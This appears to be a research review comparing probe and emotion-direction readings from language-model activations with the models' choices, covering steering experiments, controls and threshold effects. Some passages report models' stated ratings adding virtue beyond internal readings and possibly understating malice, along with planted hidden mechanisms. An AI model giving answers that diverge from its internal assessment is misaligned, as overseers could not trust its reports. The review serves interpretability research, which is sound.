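The stories never name their emotion, but they contain words that often appear near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) cites one of Anthropic's example stories for "desperate", in which a man faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. To test how much such words reveal, the paper applied a similar procedure to static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to decode emotions, even on new topics and when the emotion could not be named. Directions from stories were 6 to 28 percentage points more accurate than the vectors for the emotion words alone, but the word vectors reproduced most of the evidence.

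The corresponding baseline for preferences would score each activity, without using Claude, by how close its words are to "blissful" or "hostile". "Defraud" would presumably be close to "hostile". If that baseline also correlated with the Elo scores at around 0.7, the match would be weak evidence of what the model represents internally.

Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence that their directions can register meaning that the average of the words would miss. They changed only the dose in a message from someone who had taken Tylenol, and the "afraid" reading rose as the dose became dangerous. In a similar message, the dose affected the "terrified" reading mainly in later layers, after the model had combined the number with its context. It is still unclear how much this sensitivity to context contributes to the correlation with preferences, since most of the 64 activities are obviously pleasant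 or unpleasant.

It is also unclear whose attitude the reading reflects. The researchers found that the emotion directions mostly encode whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than a lasting state of the assistant. They tend to track the user's emotions when measured on the user's words. A high "hostile" reading on the description of a fraud could therefore reflect the hostility of the act and not the assistant's attitude toward it, and the assistant would avoid the fraud because its developers trained it to. Repeating the measurement with Damien Kross, the cruel persona from the Gemma experiments, would separate the two explanations. If he chose the fraud and the reading stayed just as hostile, the reading would reflect the activity rather than his view of it.

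The two prompts also make agreement easier. One asks what the model would prefer and the other how it would feel, so both call for an evaluation of the activity. The choices are hypothetical, because the model never has to do what it picked, and both the paper and Anthropic's summary describe the preferences as self-reported. The 0.71 correlation is therefore between an internal reading and a stated preference, and it could be different for choices the model must carry out.

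### Good, true and about to say yes

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, derived a direction without labelling the activations. They gave Qwen2.5-14B 134 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option," and asked it to answer "A" if it supported the statement and "B" if it opposed it. They then calculated the first principal component of the activations at the last token before the answer, the direction along which the activations vary most. In layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and readings along it correlated with the model's decision at 0.892.

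This correlation is higher than the one for "blissful", but a high correlation was also much easier to get here. The researchers selected the statements so that the model would support about half of them, and took the reading when the model was about to answer. The coming answer may well be the largest difference between the prompts, so the match is closer to the guaranteed one between final logits and choices. The researchers found a similar direction when the model gave ratings from 0 to 9, so the direction isn't just a code for the letter "A".

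Lu and colleagues obtained a valence axis by repeating the procedure while the model classified 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. Readings of the activations for these words along this axis and along the first direction correlated at 0.964. They obtained a third direction while the model judged whether one letter precedes another in the alphabet, and its readings correlated with those of the first at 0.995. They conclude that the model evaluates what is good and what is true along a shared direction, which they call the valence-assent axis.

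Those correlations make the directions look more alike than they are. The researchers also compared the directions themselves and found a similarity of 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. The readings can correlate more strongly than this because the activations probably form two clusters, one for each answer, and any direction that separates the clusters will give similar readings. For example, suppose the clusters lie ten standard deviations apart along each of two directions, and the variation within clusters is unrelated. The variance between clusters is then 5² = 25 times the variance within them, so the readings correlate at 25/26 = 0.96 even though they share only the split between answers.

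Results from some of the smaller models show that the axis follows the model's answer rather than the truth. Gemma 2 9B answered only 51% of the alphabet questions correctly. Readings along the axis separated its "right" answers from its "wrong" ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, where AUC is the chance that a random example of one kind scores above a random example of the other. The AUC for separating true statements from false ones was only 0.71.

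A direction that seems to encode how good something is may therefore partly encode whether the model is about to agree. The same overlap could explain why the probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on task preferences also scored true statements above false ones. Checking for this overlap would require questions that the model answers "no" to when it likes an option, such as whether it would mind doing a task.

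### Pain and pleasure in a points game

A model can also represent a quantity in detail without its choices depending on the amount. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to maximise its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In some prompts they added that picking 3 would also cause it pain, and in others that picking 2 would give it pleasure. They gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" and "intense".

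Bianco and Shiller trained linear probes on each of the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. The probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first two layers on, with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.741 for a baseline that only counted words and word pairs. That baseline score seems too low, because apart from which option carried the sensation, the prompts differed mainly in using "pain" or "pleasure", and checking for one of those words should also separate them perfectly. Bianco and Shiller warn that the early layers' success could reflect strong cues in the wording.

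The probes also predicted numerical intensity, which the prompt states outright. At the last token, probes at the best layer explained 64% to 83% of the variance, depending on the sensation and on which part of the layer's computation the probes read. Bianco and Shiller evaluated the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them, so these figures may not hold for new prompts.

The researchers' preliminary test of the model's behaviour is more informative about whether the internal readings match its choices. They sampled 50 answers at each intensity and counted how many were clear.

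| Condition | Picked 2 | Picked 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Pain for picking 3, as a number | 494 of 498 | 0 of 498 |
| Pain for picking 3, in words | 393 of 399 | 2 of 399 |
| Pleasure for picking 2, as a number | 486 of 497 | 4 of 497 |
| Pleasure for picking 2, in words | 1 of 400 | 397 of 400 |

The model avoided option 3 whether pain was rated 1 or 10 out of 10, so an accurate reading of intensity could be almost useless for predicting its choice. Knowing whether the prompt concerned pain or pleasure wouldn't help in the numerical conditions either, because the model picked option 2 in both. Pleasure changed nearly every choice when its intensity was given as a number, but almost none when it was described in words, even as "extremely intense".

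Bianco and Shiller also used the difference between the average pleasure and average pain activations as a valence direction, and compared readings along it with the logits for "2" and "3". The strongest correlation was 0.861 at the last token and about 0.985 one token earlier. These are the best results across many layers and two logits, and a difference in average logits between the pain and pleasure prompts could produce most of the correlation. The logits may well have also varied with intensity, but not enough to change the answer.

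### A value axis that measures expected success

In reinforcement learning, "value" means the future reward an agent can expect from its current situation. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for this quantity in Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They then used the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule. For the dash rule, for example, they subtracted the average activations before the dash from those after it. The attempt is certain to succeed once the dash is written, so the difference should point in the direction of higher value.

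The direction generalised to 25 rules not used to derive it, with an AUC above 0.95. It also tracked the model's confidence in other tasks. Readings fell just before Qwen backtracked on a competition maths problem, and were usually higher for correct code than for corrupted versions.

This quantity can easily differ from how strongly a model prefers a task. Among real user requests, the highest readings came from requests to extract specific facts from a passage in a fixed format. The lowest included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The *Swan Lake* reading could be low because an open-ended request has no clear standard of success, rather than because the model prefers other tasks.

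To test whether the axis measures how desirable an option is, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word from a short list. If it does, the trained word should get a higher reading than the others. When the researchers placed each word in the assistant's reply, the trained word had the highest reading in 36% of lists, up from a near-chance 21% before training. They did not find the same increase when they took readings from the list in the user's message, where the model first reads its options. They interpret the axis as the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, rather than the appeal of the word.

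A researcher using this axis to predict choices would therefore find a poor match, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't act on its values. "Value" can mean the appeal of an option, the pleasantness of what a text describes, agreement with a claim or the expected success of an attempt. Terms closer to welfare are also ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point out that Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found a direction with similar effects on confidence and backtracking, and named it a "functional welfare axis".

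### A failed reading in a model that chose well

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gave Gemma 4 31B small symbolic mazes. Each began with a choice between actions A and B, and each action led through a chain of arbitrarily named states to a reward. The model had to name the action with the better outcome. It was right in all 60 two-step test mazes and in 48 of 60 four-step ones.

Sion then tried to decode the second state on the path the model did not choose, using activations from just before the answer. This state is a fact about the rejected option rather than a valuation of it, but a failure to decode it raises the same problem of interpretation. The decoder chose from six names and had to be right in both of two related mazes, so random guessing would succeed 1/36 = 2.8% of the time. Sion fixed the decoder in advance and tested it once, on 293 pairs, where it scored 2.0%. A baseline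 that used seven features of the text and the model's own choice, but no activations, scored 19.5%.

Sion doesn't conclude from the main decoder's failure that the model chooses without representing the path it rejects, because the decoder also failed at much easier tasks. It couldn't reliably identify states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. To recognise a name, it compared the activations with a fixed vector for that name taken out of context, and this didn't work for arbitrary labels. Simple linear probes on the model's activations decoded its choice with at least 97% accuracy and scored about 0.93 on the gap between the rewards, so something close to a difference in value was readable from the activations.

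Using vectors for the names as they appeared in the prompt made the unchosen state decodable. But only two states existed at that depth, so a decoder could identify the unchosen state by finding the chosen one and selecting the other. A control that did this scored 82%, compared with 69% for the direct decoder.

In a redesigned experiment, two states branched off the unchosen path, and the researcher swapped which one led to a reward. The new decoder passed its checks, identifying a state on the chosen path among twelve candidates 89% of the time. For the unchosen path, it scored 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion treats this result as exploratory because the decoder might miss other forms of the information, and a new test with about 600 maze families would have had only a 35% chance of detecting an effect this small.

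The same standard should apply when an emotion direction or value axis fails to predict choices. Before calling the failure a mismatch, researchers need to show that the reading works on the options the model chose between, for example by checking that it detects a difference they deliberately introduced.

### Comparing the correlations with those of trained probes

The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on Gemma's choices correlated with fitted utilities at 0.867. It appears to match choices better than the emotion directions do, but some advantage is expected because, given enough data, a probe that can use any direction should do at least as well as one direction fixed in advance. This holds even if the fixed direction captures the model's valuations perfectly and the probe gains only by adding features that happen to predict choice.

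The figures also come from very different experiments.

| | Emotion directions | Choice-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma-3-27B |
| Options tested | 64 activities in eight categories | 1,000 tasks from five collections |
| Use of choices | Comparing 171 directions | Fitting 5,376 weights |
| Prompt for the reading | How would you feel about this? | The task by itself |
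| Choices | Hypothetical | Followed by doing the task |
| Correlation | 0.71 and −0.74 | 0.867 |

Sofroniew and colleagues also read activations in middle layers that their steering experiments had identified as relevant to these preferences, so the model's choices had some influence on which layers they read.

The spread of the options alone could account for the difference. If the errors in the probe's readings stayed the same but Gemma's tasks varied 42% less in utility, the correlation of 0.867 would fall to 0.71. Likewise, the "blissful" correlation would fall from 0.71 to about 0.45 if preferences for the activities were half as spread out. Since Sofroniew and colleagues deliberately included both very appealing and very repugnant activities, their correlation may be higher than it would be for a typical set of tasks.

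A fair comparison would use the same model, options and choices for both readings. Researchers could then check whether the trained probe still predicts choices among options with equal emotion readings. If it didn't, most of what the probe learned from choices could be obtained from stories alone. If it did, researchers would have to find out whether the extra information was about value or just the kind of task.

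## Steering experiments: does changing the reading change the choice?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe can predict a model's choices from information that later layers never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a clear case of unused information in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image showing the objects, but altering those activations did not affect the answer. Altering them in the middle layers did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there.

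*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, treats steering as a separate standard from accurate prediction, even when a probe predicts well on inputs that researchers have deliberately changed. In a steering test, researchers replace the residual-stream vector x at an option's tokens with

x′ = x + c L ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, L is the average length of the activations at that layer, and c is the strength of the push. This changes the reading by construction, so the informative result is whether the choice changes too.

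Any large enough disturbance might change a choice, so researchers also add random vectors of the same length as controls. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that a random vector is almost perpendicular to the one being tested. In Gemma-3-27B's 5,376 dimensions, the typical cosine between them is 1/√5376, or about 0.014. The controls therefore show how a disturbance of that size affects choices when it barely changes the reading.

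### Raising one task and lowering another

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma on 150 pairs of tasks, with each pair in both orders. In layer 23, they added the probe's direction at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at c = −0.06 and about 99% of the time at c = +0.06. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Random directions of the same length had no effect.

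The researchers chose the range of c after seeing the results, partly because Gemma's output became less coherent at higher strengths. At c = 0.10, about 90% of its answers were still coherent, so incoherence can't explain an almost complete reversal at 0.06.

Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down reliably made Gemma pick the other, but steering one up made Gemma only slightly more likely to pick it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already rates most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase. Damien Kross, the cruel persona, dislikes harmless tasks, and steering one up had a much larger effect on his choices, which supports this explanation.

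The direction came from the default assistant's choices, but it also steered the six other personas. When the researchers pushed both tasks, the steered task's share of choices rose from about 5% to 95% on average. As before, pushing only one task produced about half that swing.

These results also count against the idea that the probe detects compliance with the persona prompt. Steering a harmless task upward made Kross choose it, even though his prompt tells him to despise such tasks. If the probe detected compliance, this should not have happened. Steering still worked when the researchers moved his persona prompt to an earlier message, with a range of 10% to 90% instead of 6% to 94%. The direction also changes how readily Gemma refuses requests, so its influence isn't limited to comparisons between tasks.

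### Making an activity "blissful" or "hostile"

The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues derived from stories also change choices. They divided their 64 activities into two halves, added an emotion direction to the tokens of one half, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare all the activities again. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If an activity had a 50% chance of being chosen over another before steering, these changes would raise that chance to 77% with "blissful" and lower it to 15% with "hostile".

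The researchers tested 35 emotions. The effect of steering with each one correlated at 0.85 with how well its reading had predicted preferences. A general disturbance to the model would not produce this pattern, so the 35 directions are useful controls for one another. But they are not 35 independent tests, because many differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is.

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude with a large strength, 0.5 across several middle layers, which is about eight times the highest strength in the main Gemma experiment. The two models may tolerate steering differently, but the Claude result is less informative about the effects of small changes.

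Steering along a direction that sounds favourable does not always change the model's choice. Jiang and colleagues found that increasing activations along their value axis at an option's tokens in the user's message did not make the assistant pick that option more often. This fits their view that the axis represents expected success rather than an option's appeal.

### Pain, pleasure and the missing random control

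Bianco and Shiller found a weaker effect in Gemma 2 9B with their points game, in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and the prompt attaches pain to 3 or pleasure to 2. They steered along the difference between the model's average pleasure and pain activations, at the last token in layer 15. Without steering, the logit for "2" was 1.25 higher than that for "3", so "2" had 78% of the two digits' combined probability. Adding the direction at a strength of 200 raised the logit gap to 2.19 and the share to 90%. Subtracting it lowered the gap to −0.31 and the share to 42%.

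To check their method, they also steered along the difference between the model's output weights for the two digits, a direction that should strongly affect the answer. At the same strength, this moved the lead by 50 points in one direction and 59 in the other. Near zero, it moved the lead by 0.41 per unit of strength.

The check gives a rough estimate of a random direction's effect. For a small push, the effect of a direction v is g · v, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the lead rises fastest. Since one direction of length 1 has an effect of 0.41, g must have a length of at least 0.41. A random direction in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have an effect of at least 0.41/√3584 ≈ 0.007 per unit. The pleasure–pain direction's effect in that layer was at most 0.005. Its effects at a strength of 200 are also close to those a random direction might have. Bianco and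 Shiller report no random-direction control, so their result is weak evidence that this direction has any special influence on the choice. All the leads they report are multiples of 1/32, so rounding may also have hidden small effects.

In the same experiment, adding the direction in layer 13 lowered the lead for "2" instead of raising it. Replacing the last token's entire layer-15 activations with the average from pain or pleasure prompts did not change the lead. Bianco and Shiller think the relevant information may be spread across several parts of the model. They may also have missed it because they examined only the first 16 of 42 layers.

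### Directions fitted to a model's own choices

A direction derived from choices might steer choices better than one derived from the meanings of words. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, tested this on the same model with gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100. After each choice between two gambles, they kept the one the model had picked and replaced the other with a random new one. If choices follow Luce's rule, each gamble is kept in proportion to how strongly the model prefers it, so they estimated the strength of these preferences from 3,000 choices. They then fitted a direction that predicted these strengths from the model's activations when it considered one gamble at a time.

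One study compared a fitted direction with a contrastive direction, the difference between average activations for 20 words such as "danger" and 19 such as "safety". It also fitted a second direction to the model's stated willingness to pay for each gamble. On four new decisions, including a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, steering with either fitted direction made the model more or less willing to take risks, while the contrastive direction had little effect.

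The choice-based direction was also the best at changing the model's risk ratings for 150 real activities. But fitted directions didn't always do better. When the researchers pushed towards caution, the contrastive direction changed the ratings more than the price-based one did.

Lists of single words are also a weak basis for a contrastive direction, so Zhu and colleagues have not shown that contrastive methods are worse in general. A direction that separates two kinds of prompt well may still steer poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting formatting instructions. The direction that best separated the two kinds of prompt scored 0.156 on the paper's measure of control, while an average of several probes' directions scored 0.530.

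The fitted directions worked best on choices at layer 39 of 42, where little processing remains before the answer. In Zhu and colleagues' example prompt, the risky gamble is option A. If it always was, a direction that merely raised the logit for "A" would appear to make the model more risk-seeking. Swapping the options would test this. The directions also affected ratings, which makes a pure letter bias less likely, but the best results on ratings came from other layers.

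### Where researchers can read a preference and where they can change it

Gilg and colleagues predicted Gemma's utilities best from layer 32 but steered its choices best at layer 23. A probe at layer 23 read the preference about as well as the one at layer 32, correlating with utilities at 0.874. The layers differ in whether steering the tasks' tokens still has an effect.

One experiment helps explain why. The researchers copied activations from the end of the user's message into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order.

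| Test on Gemma-3-27B (62 layers) | Layers with the strongest results |
|---|---|
| Steering the tasks' tokens | 17–26, with a peak at 23 |
| Copying the end of the message | 28–34, where over half of choices flipped |
| Predicting utilities from the end of the message | 26–35, with a peak at 32 |

Copying had almost no effect before layer 25 or from layer 35 onwards. The simplest explanation is that the model processes each task at that task's tokens, gathers the result at the end of the message, and then uses it to begin the reply. Once the model has gathered the result, changing the tasks' tokens would be too late to affect the choice. A probe can still read the preference after layer 35, even though changing it at the end of the message then has almost no effect on the choice.

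The copied activations seem to contain something closer to a decision than a valuation. Suppose Gemma prefers the same task in both orders. If copying flips its answer, it picks the less preferred task, because that task is in the position the preferred task had in the other prompt. If the activations had carried a value attached to the preferred task, Gemma would still have picked that task.

Other models show a similar mismatch. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested three multimodal models. The best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the way through each model, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29% of the way through to the last layer. The wide range for probing may not mean much. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that probes' accuracy barely changed after the first three-eighths of a model, so small errors can determine which layer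 scores highest.

### The failure in Qwen

In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe correlated with utilities at 0.946, higher than in Gemma, but steering barely worked. The best of six layers produced a swing of 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues tested only ten pairs, too few to distinguish 6 points from zero but enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's in those layers. Raising the steering strength up to c = 2, where the added vector is twice as long as a typical activation, produced swings of 5 to 17 points with no clear trend.

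The researchers suggest that Qwen's architecture may be responsible. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Earlier work found that steering along one direction has weaker effects in such models.

The choice of layers is another possible reason. Gemma's steering window runs from 27% to 42% of the way through the model. The Qwen layers were at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%, so none fell within that range. Qwen's window could be elsewhere, but if it is narrow, these six layers might easily have missed it.

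Later layers may also undo a change made in a single layer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer changed a probe's reading there, but the change disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers together carried the change through to the output. Researchers could check for this in Qwen by steering one layer and reading the probe in later ones. Until they do, the failure is weak evidence that Qwen's choices don't depend on what the probe reads. But it shows that a highly accurate probe may not give researchers a practical way to change a model's choices.

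### Other ways steering could change a choice

Steering can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small example. A network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and answers "A" if any of its three internal units is active. One of those units computes

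max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A contains the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit is zero for all four. Class A's average minus class B's is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). For that input, the unit equals 0.5 and the other two units are zero. The network answers "A", as a researcher would hope, but only because of a unit that is never active on ordinary inputs.

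Checking whether the altered activations look normal doesn't reliably detect this problem. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden mechanisms in four language models and measured how far each intervention moved the activations from ordinary ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted mechanism usually left the activations closer to ordinary ones than other successful interventions did.

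A better test was to restrict activity in later layers to the range seen on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and then check how much of the effect remained. The test worked well when individual units had left their normal range, but less reliably when only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on this out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention. Nobody appears to have applied the test to the preference experiments.

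Steering could also make a task more noticeable, or change what the model takes the task to be. Steering toward "hostile" on the tokens for formatting a spreadsheet might make Claude treat the job as a hostile act. Rejecting it would then be a normal response to what Claude saw as a different task. Sofroniew and colleagues examined how steering affected the model's understanding of the options, an important check for any experiment of this kind. Researchers can ask the steered model to describe each option, or check that it carries out the task as written.

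Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out every explanation based on salience. They could test for this by asking the model which task it would rather avoid. A direction that makes a task more attractive should make the model name that task less often, whereas one that only draws attention to the task should make the model name it more often.

The direction may also overlap with a feature that affects choice for other reasons, such as how easy a task looks. Random directions are a poor control for this because they barely overlap with that feature. Directions fitted to effort, topic or length would be better controls. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) show that overlap with a probe is a poor guide to what a model uses. They broke activations into many simpler features and compared two ways of choosing which to alter. Altering features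 chosen partly for how they activate on real text changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as altering those most closely aligned with a truth probe's direction.

### Does the direction matter when nobody is steering?

A large steering effect shows that a model responds to a direction, but how much that direction contributes to ordinary choices also depends on how much activations normally vary along it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the log-odds of a preferred output as rising in proportion to steering strength until the activations leave their normal range. The slope depends on how well the steering direction lines up with the direction the model responds to, not on how much ordinary inputs differ along it.

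In the Gemma experiment, steering at c = 0.06 moved an even choice to 99%, a change of 4.6 in log-odds. With one task raised and the other lowered, this adds a gap between them equal to 12% of the typical activation length. If the response is proportional, a natural gap of 1%, meaning one present without steering, would change the log-odds by only 0.38 and turn an even choice into 59%. A natural gap of 10% would turn it into 98%. Both cases are compatible with the same steering curve, but if natural gaps are around 1%, the direction would have little influence on most choices. Measuring the natural gaps would distinguish the two cases. Bianco and Shiller recommend expressing steering strengths in units of natural variation for a similar reason.

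Researchers can also remove the direction and see whether choices change. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to test whether language models relied on information that probes could decode. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from the activations at every token, Gemma's usual choice stayed the same on 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they did so at layer 23, where steering works best. Removing a random direction changed about 4% to 25% of choices.

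Gilg and colleagues conclude that the model can use other directions to choose. Several other directions predict its preferences on familiar topics, so the information may be redundant, and removing all of these directions together would be a stronger test. They also mention that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations to matter, but then it is odd that removing a random direction had a larger effect. The random directions may have overlapped with large components that are the same in every prompt and that the model needs for other purposes. *Steering the Language Axis* avoids this problem by removing only the deviation from the average along the chosen direction.

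The most direct test would be to take two tasks that Gemma rates very differently and swap only the components of their activations along the preference direction. Both values would be ones the model produces on its own, although their combination with the rest of the activations could still be unusual. If Gemma's preference reversed, that would be good evidence that ordinary differences along the direction influence its choices. The removal experiment suggests that most of Gemma's choices would stay the same.

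## Studies comparing stated values, internal readings and behaviour

A model can represent two options differently and still give the same answer about both, because it has to turn an internal score into a word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They asked it to answer YES or NO to whether a candidate conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time.

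### A threshold in the wrong place

A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on argument structures left out of the probe's training. Most of this information was also in the model's output, which suggests that the model was not concealing it. The logit for YES minus the logit for NO, which Villuri and colleagues call the margin, had an AUC of 0.887. However, every margin was positive, so the model favoured YES for both valid and invalid conclusions. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes.

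The same could happen with preferences. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would like to do each of six tasks, and its pairwise choices show that it prefers the first three to the last three.

| Task | Margin | Answer with threshold at 0 | Answer with threshold at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a comic story | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| Solve a puzzle | 3.5 | YES | YES |
| Explain a poem | 2.8 | YES | YES |
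| Format a table | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| Sort a list | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| Convert units | 1.9 | YES | NO |

The margin correctly orders eight of the nine possible pairs of a preferred and a less preferred task, an AUC of 0.89. Judging by its answers alone, the model seems to like all the tasks equally. Moving the threshold to 2.6 makes five of the six answers match its choices without changing the order of the tasks.

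Villuri and colleagues made the same correction, fitting one threshold on 29 argument structures, applying it to the thirtieth, and repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, which is about the best a single threshold on the margin can achieve. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy for an AUC of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(A)/√2), or 80% for an AUC of 0.887. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, moving the average margin almost exactly to zero and raising accuracy to 82% while leaving the order of the margins largely unchanged.

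When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the probe with the margin helps to identify the cause.

| Probe | Margin | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks well | Ranks well | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| Ranks well | Near chance | The information doesn't reach the answer |
| Near chance | Near chance | There is nothing a linear probe can find |

Qwen3-0.6B mostly had the first problem. The probe's AUC was only 0.076 above the margin's, and the difference shrank to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Part of the probe's success also came from the conclusions themselves, since a probe reached 0.817 even without the premises in the prompt. In a second task, the model had to judge where an ant ended up after four to six moves on a grid. The probe and the margin were both close to chance on this task, as in the last row.

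Moving the threshold doesn't fix every error. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards.

These experiments measure a belief about logic, so they don't show how often valuations go wrong in this way. But the answer to any yes-or-no question, including whether a model is willing to do a task, depends on whether a margin passes a threshold. If such answers don't match a decoded valuation, researchers should check the margin before concluding that the model ignores or hides the valuation. Pairwise choices are less vulnerable to this problem because researchers can swap the options.

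### A motive read from activations and from a rating

Ratings are harder to compare with a probe's readings because the two have different units. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, put them on one scale to study how Google's Gemma 4 12B explains other people's behaviour. In their scenario, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The model rated twelve possible motives, such as wanting to help others or to humiliate them, from 1 to 6. It attributed less malice to a whistleblower than people did, and Wu and Shi wanted to know whether it represented the malice internally but left it out of its ratings.

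They took both measurements at the token just before the answer. The expressed rating is the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The internal reading comes from a linear probe for the motive. To train the probes, the researchers wrote 70 everyday stories in four versions, which differ only in whether the stated motive is duty, concern for others, self-interest or intent to harm. The stories also define the common scale:

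index = (score − average for the opposite motive) / (average for this motive − average for the opposite motive)

Here, duty is the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others is the opposite of self-interest. Suppose the model's average rating for duty is 2.5 on the stories about harm and 5 on the stories about duty. A rating of 4.5 is 80% of the way between those averages, so its index is 0.8. If the probe's averages on the same stories are −4 and 6, a reading of 1 has an index of 0.5, which is 0.3 lower than the index for the model's stated rating.

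| Motive | Told the office: internal | Told the office: expressed | Told the authorities: internal | Told the authorities: expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Before the main run, Wu and Shi registered a rule that a gap would count only if its 95% interval excluded zero in both of these conditions. By that rule, the model expressed more duty (by 0.49 and 0.61) and more concern for others (by 0.74 and 0.67) than the probes measured, and no gap counted for self-interest or intent to harm. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice in the first place and adds virtue when it answers.

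The conclusion about malice is the less secure of the two. For intent to harm, the gaps were −0.12 (interval −0.12 to 0.06) and −0.15 (interval −0.15 to 0.06). Both estimates lie at the lower end of their intervals, so nearly all the resampled datasets gave higher values than the real one, and the resampling itself probably shifted the result. A standard alternative, which reflects the interval around the estimate, gives −0.30 to −0.12 and −0.36 to −0.15. Neither interval includes zero, so the model may be suppressing a small amount of malice.

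A curved relationship between the internal reading and the rating could explain why they differ between the two ends of the scale, but not the extra virtue. If the reading and rating match at 0 and 1, no steadily rising curve can turn an internal 0.69 into an expressed 1.18. For concern for others, a higher reading even came with a lower rating. When Dr Bauer went to a newspaper, the internal reading was higher than in the other two cases, at 0.27, but the rating was lower, at 0.50.

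The rating must therefore depend on something the probe doesn't detect. This could be a tendency to give generous answers or part of how the model represents motives. The probe for self-interest does seem to miss something. Adding a sentence saying that the two doctors were rivals for a position raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03.

The model attributes these motives to somebody else, so they aren't direct evidence of what the model itself prefers. The method would transfer easily to the model's own preferences, though. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would enjoy an activity. Researchers could read a probe at the token before that number, and use activities the model reliably chooses or avoids to set the two ends of the scale.

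### The same push on self-reports and on risk-taking

Researchers can also compare a model's self-reports with its behaviour by making the same internal change in both settings. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered personality and risk questionnaires, and again while they played two gambling games. The player decides how many cards to turn over in one game and how far to pump up a balloon that may burst in the other.

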